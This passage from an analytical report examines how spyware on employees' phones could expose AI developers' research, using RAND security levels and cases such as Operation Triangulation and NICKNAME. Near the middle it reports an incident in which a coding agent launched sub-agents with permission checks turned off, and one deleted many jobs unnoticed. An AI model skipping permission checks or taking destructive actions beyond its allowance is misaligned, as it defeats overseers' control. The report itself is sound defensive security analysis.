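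One of the two projects was a prototype isolated environment. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it was planning to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". Most of the work so far has gone into measuring how much the isolation would reduce productivity, and the company did not focus on physical security to match. That gap matters because a phone can still record the people using an isolated network.

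According to the commentary on the August report, Anthropic designed its current ASL-3 protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excludes sophisticated insiders and states that use new chains of zero-day flaws, and says no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers. A state that uses a new zero-click chain on an employee's phone belongs in the excluded group, so Anthropic doesn't promise to keep it from reaching the weights, though this doesn't show that the state could reach them from the phone.

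Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that the whole industry reach roughly RAND's security level 4 once models pass certain thresholds, such as being able to replace a company's entire research staff. Anthropic doesn't commit to doing so alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. The argument is more convincing for pausing development than for security, since a company can improve its security without stopping its research. But level 4 would slow the research down, so the concern about competitors still partly applies.

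Outsiders can verify very little of this. They can compare versions of the documents to see whether Anthropic changed a goal or missed a date, but they can't see whether a control works. The August report includes caveats about six of the ten controls, but readers of the public version can't see the caveats or tell which controls they apply to. thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that helps oversee the company could have asked for an outside review of the report but had not.

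An outside review can show whether a risk report supports its conclusions. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the evaluation organization METR, drew on unpublished information and found that this section of an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion. The section was about AI that automates research, so the review does not cover the protection of weights. For now, Anthropic's admissions are probably the most believable parts of its account, since a company gains little by inventing weaknesses.

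Anthropic shares the complete roadmap with all its full-time employees, partly because it wants them to work toward the roadmap's goals. If staff can open it on their phones, an implant on any of those phones could collect details of the company's protections that the public version leaves out.

### Routes from the phone to other equipment

An attacker might try to get around some of these barriers by using the phone's physical position. The attacker may be in another country, but the phone is inside the building, close to laptops and connected to other devices.

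**Office Wi-Fi.** An infected phone on the office network can reach any system the network allows it to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give two examples of serious Wi-Fi flaws. One, from 2017, was in chips used in billions of phones and let an attacker run code on a phone as it connected to a network. The other, from 2024, let someone near certain industrial wireless access points run code on them. Researchers discovered both flaws, and neither example is of a break-in that started with an employee's phone. The simplest control is to give phones a separate network that connects only to the internet.

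**A paired laptop.** People connect phones to laptops to charge them, copy photos or share an internet connection. Real attacks over this kind of link are better documented, although not with phones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the security company ESET, which counted 17 malware frameworks over 15 years that used USB devices to get into networks with no internet connection. A phone on a cable is also a USB device, so a company that bans USB sticks but lets people charge phones from their laptops has left a gap. At level 3, the company disables ports that staff don't need.

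Convenience features may be a bigger problem than cables. Some phones and laptops share a clipboard, so an engineer can copy text on the laptop and paste it on the phone. An implant on the phone might then collect a password or a piece of code without attacking the laptop. RAND's level 3 measures include limits on copying from work laptops to unmanaged devices, which should prevent this.

**A door pass.** Some companies let staff open doors with their phones. If the pass is in secure hardware, an implant shouldn't be able to copy it, and an attacker would still need somebody at the door. The phone is probably more useful for showing when the office is empty. Attackers have also broken into building systems directly. In 2021, a group got into the security cameras of customers of Verkada, which runs them over the internet, but the published account doesn't involve a staff phone. At level 4,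 sensitive areas also require a fingerprint or another biometric check, so a phone alone wouldn't open those doors.

**Bluetooth.** In 2017, researchers disclosed eight Bluetooth flaws that affected 5.3 billion phones, computers and other devices. An attacker could use them without pairing, and malicious code could have spread from one nearby device to the next. In late 2025, a flaw in a Google pairing system let strangers connect to people's headphones and listen in. Like the Wi-Fi examples, these are researchers' disclosures, not reports of attacks on a company. Updates fix such flaws on phones and laptops, but people rarely update their headphones, so wired ones are safer for sensitive calls.

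Of these four, the link to a laptop is probably the most useful to an attacker, because the laptop is the machine that company systems trust. Each of the four leads only to the first barrier or two, and the attacker would need more exploits to get further.

A coding agent could be a shorter route than any of them if an employee can direct it from a phone. The commentary on Anthropic's report describes an accident that shows why. An employee whose AI use the company didn't log gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of servers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, and Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone.

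No attacker or phone was involved. Anthropic has since added controls that it says would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks. But an attacker directing such an agent would have had the agent's access with nobody watching.

### RAND's rules for phones

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out rules for protecting insights in which each level is much stricter than the last and includes the rules of the levels below it.

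At level 2, the company enrolls every phone that can open research systems in device management software, which keeps the phones encrypted and updated. The company also bars staff from sending sensitive insights by text, personal email or messaging apps it doesn't manage. The authors expect little disruption at this level. The main burden on staff is having to accept their employer's software on a phone or carry a second one. These rules make infection harder but don't stop an implant that arrives through an unknown flaw.

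Level 3 bans personal devices from AI research, even if the owner could connect securely. The company either turns off email on phones or requires an approved app in place of the built-in one, especially on iPhones. Staff are also supposed to stay logged out of mobile email when they aren't using it. These rules remove much of what an implant could copy, but they noticeably inconvenience staff. A researcher can't check an experiment from the train, and a colleague in another time zone may wait until morning for an answer.

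At level 4, phones that staff use for any insight-related work run in a hardened mode such as Lockdown Mode. Staff may not share or store insights in any mobile messaging app, including end-to-end encrypted ones. In some offices, people must store phones, watches and other outside devices at the door, and the company checks that they do. These buildings have no Wi-Fi, and the most sensitive conversations take place in soundproof rooms.

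The rule for those offices bars personal and unapproved devices but allows ones the company manages. A zero-click implant can infect a managed phone too, so a company worried about implants should keep all phones out.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect level 4 to change how an organization works. Staff can reach sensitive systems remotely only from approved fixed locations, and they need permission for international travel. The organization also has to solve smaller problems, such as how a school can reach a parent whose phone is in a locker and how on-call engineers will receive alerts. Phone-based logins stop working inside, which is another reason to use security keys.

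Level 5 requires facilities built to the standard that US intelligence agencies use for some of their most sensitive information. Nobody may work on the protected insights or discuss them outside these facilities, even in private. Some staff might have to live on site. The rules allow no exceptions, even when a critical system is down. The facilities can take years to plan and build, and a company may need the government's help, so it can't move to level 5 when it first learns of a threat.

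### Thirty days on one researcher's phone

Suppose an attacker spends 30 days reading and listening through the phone of Mara, an imaginary researcher who works on training methods. She works 21 of those days and talks about her research for two hours on each, in meetings, over lunch and on calls from home. Her company requires a managed laptop and a security key for research systems. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how much difference the rules about phones can make.

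At level 2, the phone is on the table for most of these conversations, so the attacker can record up to 42 hours of them. The attacker can also read the work email and chat on Mara's phone. Because the company shares research only with people who need it, the attacker learns a lot about her project and much less about the others. Any passwords and session tokens on the phone give access to the services she can use from there, but not to the research servers. The attacker also sees her private messages and can tell which colleagues she relies on.

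At level 4, Mara's phone is harder to infect, but suppose the attacker succeeds. She now spends 90 of her 120 daily minutes of research talk in a secure area, with her phone in a locker. Company rules also forbid her to share insights through phone apps. If she breaks the rules in one-tenth of the remaining conversations, the attacker gets 21 × 0.5 × 0.1, or about one hour of conversation, over the 30 days.

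That is a very large reduction, though one hour is still enough to explain an idea. The attacker can also tell when Mara is in the secure area, because her phone spends every morning in the same locker. With a second infected phone, the attacker could work out who is there with her.

Mara's private life is nearly as exposed as it was at level 2, because she takes the phone home. Level 4 requires staff with access to the most sensitive insights to tell the company about relationships that someone could use to pressure them, which removes some opportunities for blackmail. But stricter rules are also easier to break, and if the attacker records Mara discussing her work on a forbidden call, she has a new reason to fear exposure.

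The phone does not hold the weights or give the attacker a direct way to them in either case. To get further, the attacker would have to compromise Mara's laptop or persuade her to help, and would then face the two-person approval and the limits on outgoing data.

The table shows how each control affects the four things a phone might yield once the implant is running. It excludes any effect a control has on preventing infection.

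| Control | Stolen credentials | Research and plans | Leverage over staff | Path to other machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device management (level 2) | Survive | Survive | Survives | Survives |
| Need-to-know sharing (level 2) | Survive, but open less | Limited to the owner's projects | Survives | Survives |
| No personal devices for research, restricted mobile email (level 3) | Of little use for research systems | Fewer messages; speech survives | Survives | Narrower |
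| No phones in secure areas (level 4) | Survive | Speech survives only outside those areas | Survives | Closed inside those areas |
| No insights in phone apps (level 4) | Survive | Survive only if staff break the rule | Survives, and may grow | Survives |
| Intelligence-standard facilities, no outside work (level 5) | Of almost no use for research systems | Survive only if staff break the rules | Survives | Closed for research systems |
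| Two-person approval for weights | Not enough alone to open the weights | Survive | Survives, but one person's help isn't enough | Blocked at the weights without a second approval |
| Limits on outgoing data | Survive | Survive | Survives | Survives for small files; slow for weights |

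## Organizations reached through staff phones, and how they found out

Mara's thirty days are imaginary, and real cases seldom allow such a precise count of what an attacker got. News reports also tend to confuse exposure, infection and proven loss. Exposure means an attack could have reached a phone, for example because its owner visited a hacked website. Infection means the attackers ran their own code on the phone. Proven loss means somebody can show what the attackers took. There is a lot of public evidence of exposure, less of infection and very little of loss.

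### Kaspersky's own phones

Kaspersky is probably the closest publicly known case of a well-defended organization with infected phones. It sells security software, runs its own monitoring tools and employs malware analysts. In early 2023, those tools flagged odd traffic from iPhones and iPads belonging to staff at its Moscow headquarters. The devices were on the company's Wi-Fi, so the security team could record what they sent and received. Kaspersky kept that network for mobile devices only, according to *Operation Triangulation* (Paganini, 2023).

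According to Securelist, the team found that a phone would contact Apple's iMessage servers and download a few kilobytes. It would then exchange data with an unfamiliar server for less than a minute and open a longer session with one of five others. The activity stopped whenever the phone restarted. The connections were encrypted, so the team could see when a phone contacted the servers but not what it sent.

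Investigators collected phones from around the office, but the forensic software of the time couldn't copy the full contents of recent iPhones running iOS 15 or 16, so they secretly examined iTunes backups instead. They assumed that the attackers could read staff email and chat and listen through the microphones, so they met in person with their phones in airplane mode, and sometimes in bags that block radio signals. An implant could still have recorded these meetings and uploaded the audio later, so leaving the phones in another room would have been safer.

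The backups held traces of the attack, though not the exploit or the implant. They recorded data use by BackupAgent, a system program that Apple had retired years earlier and that should never have run. The attackers had deleted the attachment that carried the exploit, but its folder still showed a recent change. Kaspersky wrote a tool that looks for such traces in a backup and later released it publicly.

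To get the implant itself, the team had to let the attackers reinfect the phones. It routed several previously infected phones through its own server, set up a bot to alert it to each reinfection, and altered the attackers' code in transit so that the team could decrypt the traffic. It also damaged a few bytes of the malicious attachment during download, so the exploit never ran and never deleted the key needed to decrypt the attachment. Few companies have the skills to do this, and it worked only because the attackers kept reinfecting the phones.

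Kaspersky dates the campaign to at least 2019, and it was still running when the company disclosed it in June 2023. Those dates don't establish how long the attackers were on staff phones. A log Kaspersky published shows BackupAgent running on September 13, 2022, some months before the alarm. The program had used mobile data and no Wi-Fi, so monitoring the office Wi-Fi could not have caught that traffic.

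In *A matter of triangulation*, the company's chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky (2023), wrote that the attackers had infected several dozen iPhones belonging to middle and top managers. The spyware sent out microphone recordings, photos from messaging apps, locations and data about other activities. He also wrote that business processes and user data were "not affected".

An attacker could record managers' meetings for months without interrupting the business or opening a customer database, so Kaspersky's reassurance about its business and customer data is narrower than it sounds. The company also had a commercial interest in reassuring customers, and its chief executive wrote the same day that a lot of analysis remained. Kaspersky has not reported that the attackers moved from the phones to other company systems. This fits the view that good network design contains the damage, though outsiders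 have only the company's word for it.

Eugene Kaspersky was confident that his company was not the main target, and Kaspersky's *Connecting the dots* reports that other victims later came forward. In 2026, the company identified Coruna, an exploit kit that ended up with criminals, as an updated version of the framework used to attack its staff.

### NICKNAME and Apple's denial

iVerify's 2025 findings are the public evidence that comes closest to AI developers. In late 2024 and early 2025, the company noticed a very rare crash on iPhones belonging to people linked to political campaigns, media organizations, AI companies and governments in the United States and the European Union. The crash was in the part of iMessage that handles changes to a contact's name or picture. iVerify thinks attackers could trigger it by sending many such changes in quick succession, which makes the phone use memory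 it has already released. It named the flaw NICKNAME and considers it one possible link in a longer exploit chain.

These crashes made up about one in a million of the crash logs from a sample of 50,000 iPhones. iVerify believes attackers targeted six phones. Four had traces it associates with NICKNAME, and two had what it calls clear signs of successful exploitation. After an unusual crash on one phone, iMessage attachments appeared and disappeared in bulk within seconds, several times, which iVerify interprets as an attacker cleaning up. Axios' *Researchers uncover possible iPhone spyware campaign inside U.S.* reports that a senior government official in the EU also received a threat notification from Apple about a month after a crash.

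Apple confirmed the bug, which it fixed in iOS 18.3, but denied that anyone had used it in an attack. Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, told Axios that the company's own data from iPhones pointed to a "conventional software bug". He said Apple knew of no credible sign of an attack and that iVerify had not provided meaningful technical evidence. iVerify's Rocky Cole called the evidence circumstantial but hard to ignore.

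Each company has a commercial interest in its own version, since iVerify sells phone monitoring and Apple sells the phones. iVerify says that independent experts reviewed its work and share its conclusion that attackers are compromising phones in the United States. That conclusion is broader than the claim that somebody exploited this particular flaw.

iVerify's best argument is that the crashes appeared only on the phones of very high-value targets. How much that proves depends on whose phones were in the sample. Suppose an ordinary bug crashed four phones at random. If one phone in ten belonged to a high-value person, the chance that all four did would be 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. If nine in ten did, it would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%. iVerify's post gives no such proportion, and people who worry about spyware are probably more likely than others to install software that looks for it.

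More crash logs from the same few phones probably wouldn't settle the dispute, because a bug and an attack can corrupt memory in the same way. A captured message that triggers the flaw and then takes over a phone would prove iVerify right about the method. A record of one of the six phones contacting a known spyware server just after a crash would be strong evidence of an attack. Apple could support its explanation by publishing how often the same crash occurred across all iPhones and showing how ordinary use triggers it.

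Even if iVerify is right, it hasn't said whether either of the two phones with signs of a successful attack belonged to someone at an AI company, and it hasn't described any data leaving those phones. It notes that the Chinese government had targeted all the victims before or had reason to be interested in them, but says it doesn't have enough evidence to name the attacker.

### Advertisements that choose their victims

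In October 2026, the Citizen Lab and the advertising-security company Confiant published parallel investigations of Discover-Tech, an Israeli company that presented itself as an advertising agency. Both found that its ads tracked people and helped attackers hack their devices, according to Reuters' *Israeli firm used online ads to run vast spy operation, researchers say* (2026). Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* concludes with high confidence that attackers used this method to infect devices at Al Jazeera with spyware made by the Israeli company Candiru.

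EconoTimes' *Citizen Lab Links Discover-Tech Ads to Candiru Spyware Attacks* (2026) reports that when a website or app displayed one of the ads, code in the ad contacted Discover-Tech's server. The server apparently checked the device's internet address and advertising identifier, and sent back attack code only if the customer had selected that device. Most people who saw an ad received no attack code. Logs from infected devices showed contact with Discover-Tech after an ad appeared, then a connection to a Candiru server that checked the device before the attack continued.

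Accounts differ on how many devices the attackers infected. Smalley puts the number at 45 or more, as does a CBC report quoted in Heer's *How Targeted Ads Become a Pipeline for Zero-Click Mercenary Spyware* (2026). In its headline, the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Israeli ad-tech firm enables spyware targeting* (2026) gives at least 45 as the number of devices targeted, and EconoTimes states that the figure is not a count of confirmed infections. The safest reading is that the attackers targeted at least 45 devices and infected some of them. The devices may include computers as well as phones.

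The ads' reach was far larger. The Citizen Lab studied about four billion bidding records from four months of 2026 and found the ads on nearly 200,000 websites and apps. According to Smalley, the ads led millions of devices to contact Candiru's servers, probably so that the company could track and study those devices. The researchers also found signs that the ads had appeared on networks at NATO, the US Department of Defense, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Criminal Court.

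If an ad appeared on a NATO network, someone there opened a page or app that displayed it, but the device didn't necessarily receive attack code. Smalley writes that customers have used Discover-Tech's platform to infect officials' devices, though the researchers gave no number. The reported findings cover how the spyware reached Al Jazeera, but what the broadcaster lost remains unknown. An Al Jazeera spokesperson condemned the targeting of its staff.

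Selection by internet address should worry any employer, because an office usually has a few fixed public addresses. An attacker could in principle target whoever sees an ad on the office Wi-Fi without knowing anyone's name. Away from the office, the attacker would need something like the phone's advertising identifier. Another group that used Discover-Tech had found a way to link those identifiers to phone numbers. Google has since cut off Discover-Tech's access to its ad exchanges, but other companies could copy the method. Blocking ads on office networks and managed phones would remove most of this exposure, with little disruption to anyone's work.

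### Hacked websites and uncounted victims

Researchers discovered the APT29 campaign through hostile code on websites, before they had found any victims. The investigation behind Sekoia's *Poisoned Source* began with the site of a Ukrainian gas producer and led to a large American chemical industry association and a far-right European political party. IntelFusions' *Russia's APT29 hijacks websites to hack unpatched phones* (2026) adds a site connected with Bulgaria's military.

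The attackers also copied the websites of a London hotel near several government buildings and of the organization marking 250 years of American independence. The copies displayed the real pages while checking each visitor's phone for old software. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Russian state-linked hackers target iPhone, Android devices in zero-click espionage campaign* that the attackers controlled a web analytics service, potentially exposing the visitors of hundreds of websites, including those of Ukrainian special forces and drone makers.

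On older iPhones running iOS 16, the tools targeted cookies. On vulnerable iPhones running iOS 18.5, they could use DarkSword to copy messages, email, passwords, photos and location history. On Android phones, they took browsing data, cookies and saved Wi-Fi passwords. Sekoia did not establish how many phones the attackers compromised or how much data they obtained, and was working with national response teams to identify possible victims. It couldn't tell whether the attackers were targeting particular people or collecting from everyone and sorting the results afterwards.

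Companies can learn the most from the attack on the trade association. Attackers who want information from its members can wait for their staff to visit the association's website instead of breaking into the members themselves. The website of an AI conference, or of a hotel near one, would work just as well. A company can't secure other people's websites, but keeping its phones fully updated would have stopped this attack.

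This was probably not the group's first attempt. In *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits*, Google's Lecigne describes similar attacks through Mongolian government websites between November 2023 and July 2024. Google linked them to APT29 with moderate confidence. Those attacks also relied on flaws that already had fixes, so the group presumably still finds enough outdated phones to make the effort worthwhile.

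| Case | Exposure | Infection | Proven loss | Main public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | Not counted | Several dozen senior employees' iPhones | The company names kinds of data but no amounts or contents | Office Wi-Fi traffic, then backups and the recovered implant |
| NICKNAME | Six phones, according to iVerify | Two with signs of success; Apple disputes any attack | None | Crash logs |
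| Al Jazeera | At least 45 devices targeted | Confirmed, but accounts differ on the number | None itemized | Logs from infected devices |
| Government networks that displayed Discover-Tech's ads | Dozens of agencies and international organizations | No number published | None | Advertising records |
| APT29 | Visitors to hundreds of websites | Not established | Not established | Hostile code on websites |

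### How infections come to light

The simplest way for a victim to find out is a threat notification from Apple. In Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026), a notification led researchers to examine the activist's iPhone. They confirmed a zero-click Pegasus infection from around December 2025 and January 2026, but could not rule out other infections. A notification alone is weaker evidence than an examination because it doesn't establish that the attack succeeded. Citizen Lab's *Counterintelligence for civil society* calls notifications high-confidence indicators of targeting. Apple sends the notification to the phone's owner, so an employer may never hear of it unless staff know whom to tell.

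Crash logs are more useful for detecting failed exploits than successful ones, since a successful exploit may not crash anything. A crash can also have nothing to do with an attack, as the dispute over NICKNAME shows.

Backups preserve databases and usage records that can outlast a memory-only implant, but only those the attackers forgot to remove. Before TriangleDB ran, other code searched the phone's message database for the attack's own attachment so that it could delete the traces. That code left the data-use record behind, and anyone developing a new implant can read about the mistake in Kaspersky's article. A backup with no traces is therefore weak evidence that the phone is clean.

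Another sign in the Kaspersky case was that infected phones could no longer update iOS. A company that manages its phones could look for any that repeatedly fail to update. It should back them up before fixing them, because Kaspersky recommended a factory reset, which would also destroy evidence.

An implant can't erase network records, because the company keeps them on its own machines. But the records cover only traffic that passes through the company's network, and somebody has to notice that a server is unusual. If the operators used TriangleDB's option to upload only over Wi-Fi, that may have helped Kaspersky by sending more of the traffic through the office. An implant that uses only mobile data, or finishes in a few minutes at the owner's home, would be much harder to spot. Sending all traffic from managed phones through a company VPN would let the company see more of it, though staff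 might object, and an implant that controls the kernel might find a way around the VPN.

Researchers can also look for the servers that spyware companies use to command infected devices and receive their data. In The Record's interview *Ron Deibert*, Deibert describes this as one of the Citizen Lab's two approaches. It can expose a campaign before anyone has examined a phone, but it usually won't produce a list of victims unless the researchers also get into the servers' records or see the traffic reaching them.

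### Why the loss stays unmeasured

A company can seldom tell what it lost just from finding an infection. If an implant has erased its logs, the company may not know when the infection began, and so can't work out which meetings the attackers could have heard.

The volume of outgoing traffic can at least set an upper limit. Kaspersky's log from September 2022 shows BackupAgent sending 287,912 bytes. At 16 kilobits per second, that is room for

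287,912 × 8 / 16,000 = 144 seconds

of speech, or about 2,900 text messages of 100 characters each. The entry covers only one program on one phone, so it isn't the total for the attack. But even a complete count of bytes wouldn't distinguish a harmless chat from the details of an unreleased product.

Encryption makes it hard to learn afterwards what the attackers took. Parts of the Triangulation attack generated new keys on the phone for each infection and kept them only in memory, so recordings of old traffic were of little use. Once Kaspersky had substituted its own keys, it could follow the operators' commands to the implant from then on, but could not see what they had taken before. A company that can't do this has to assume that the attackers got everything the phone could access or record during the infection, which may greatly overstate the loss.

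### The absence of a confirmed theft from an AI developer

None of these cases includes a confirmed theft from an AI developer through a phone. NICKNAME comes closest, but both the attack and its success are disputed.

Such a theft might stay secret because the developer may never detect it, or may have little to gain from disclosing it. OpenAI kept its 2023 messaging breach from the public because it involved no customer or partner data, and a recording of a research meeting would also contain none. Kaspersky and iVerify, by contrast, sell security products and can benefit from announcing the attacks they find. The Citizen Lab mostly helps journalists, activists and politicians, so its cases are a poor guide to how often attackers target engineers.

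Silence therefore barely changes the odds. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that at least one such theft has happened, and that the public would learn of it only 10% of the time. Hearing nothing should lower that estimate to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%

If the public would learn of it 90% of the time, the same lack of public reports would lower the estimate to about 9%. Nobody knows the real disclosure rate, but the cases above suggest it is closer to the lower rate, since researchers who had the infected phones still couldn't list what the attackers took.

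A lack of reports is not evidence of a hidden theft either. Intelligence services are certainly interested in phones. CERT-FR (2025), the French government's cyber incident response team, describes phones as attractive targets for collecting intelligence and discusses operations sponsored by companies as well as by states. But an attacker interested in an AI developer may have found a cheaper way in, or may have infected a phone and heard nothing useful.
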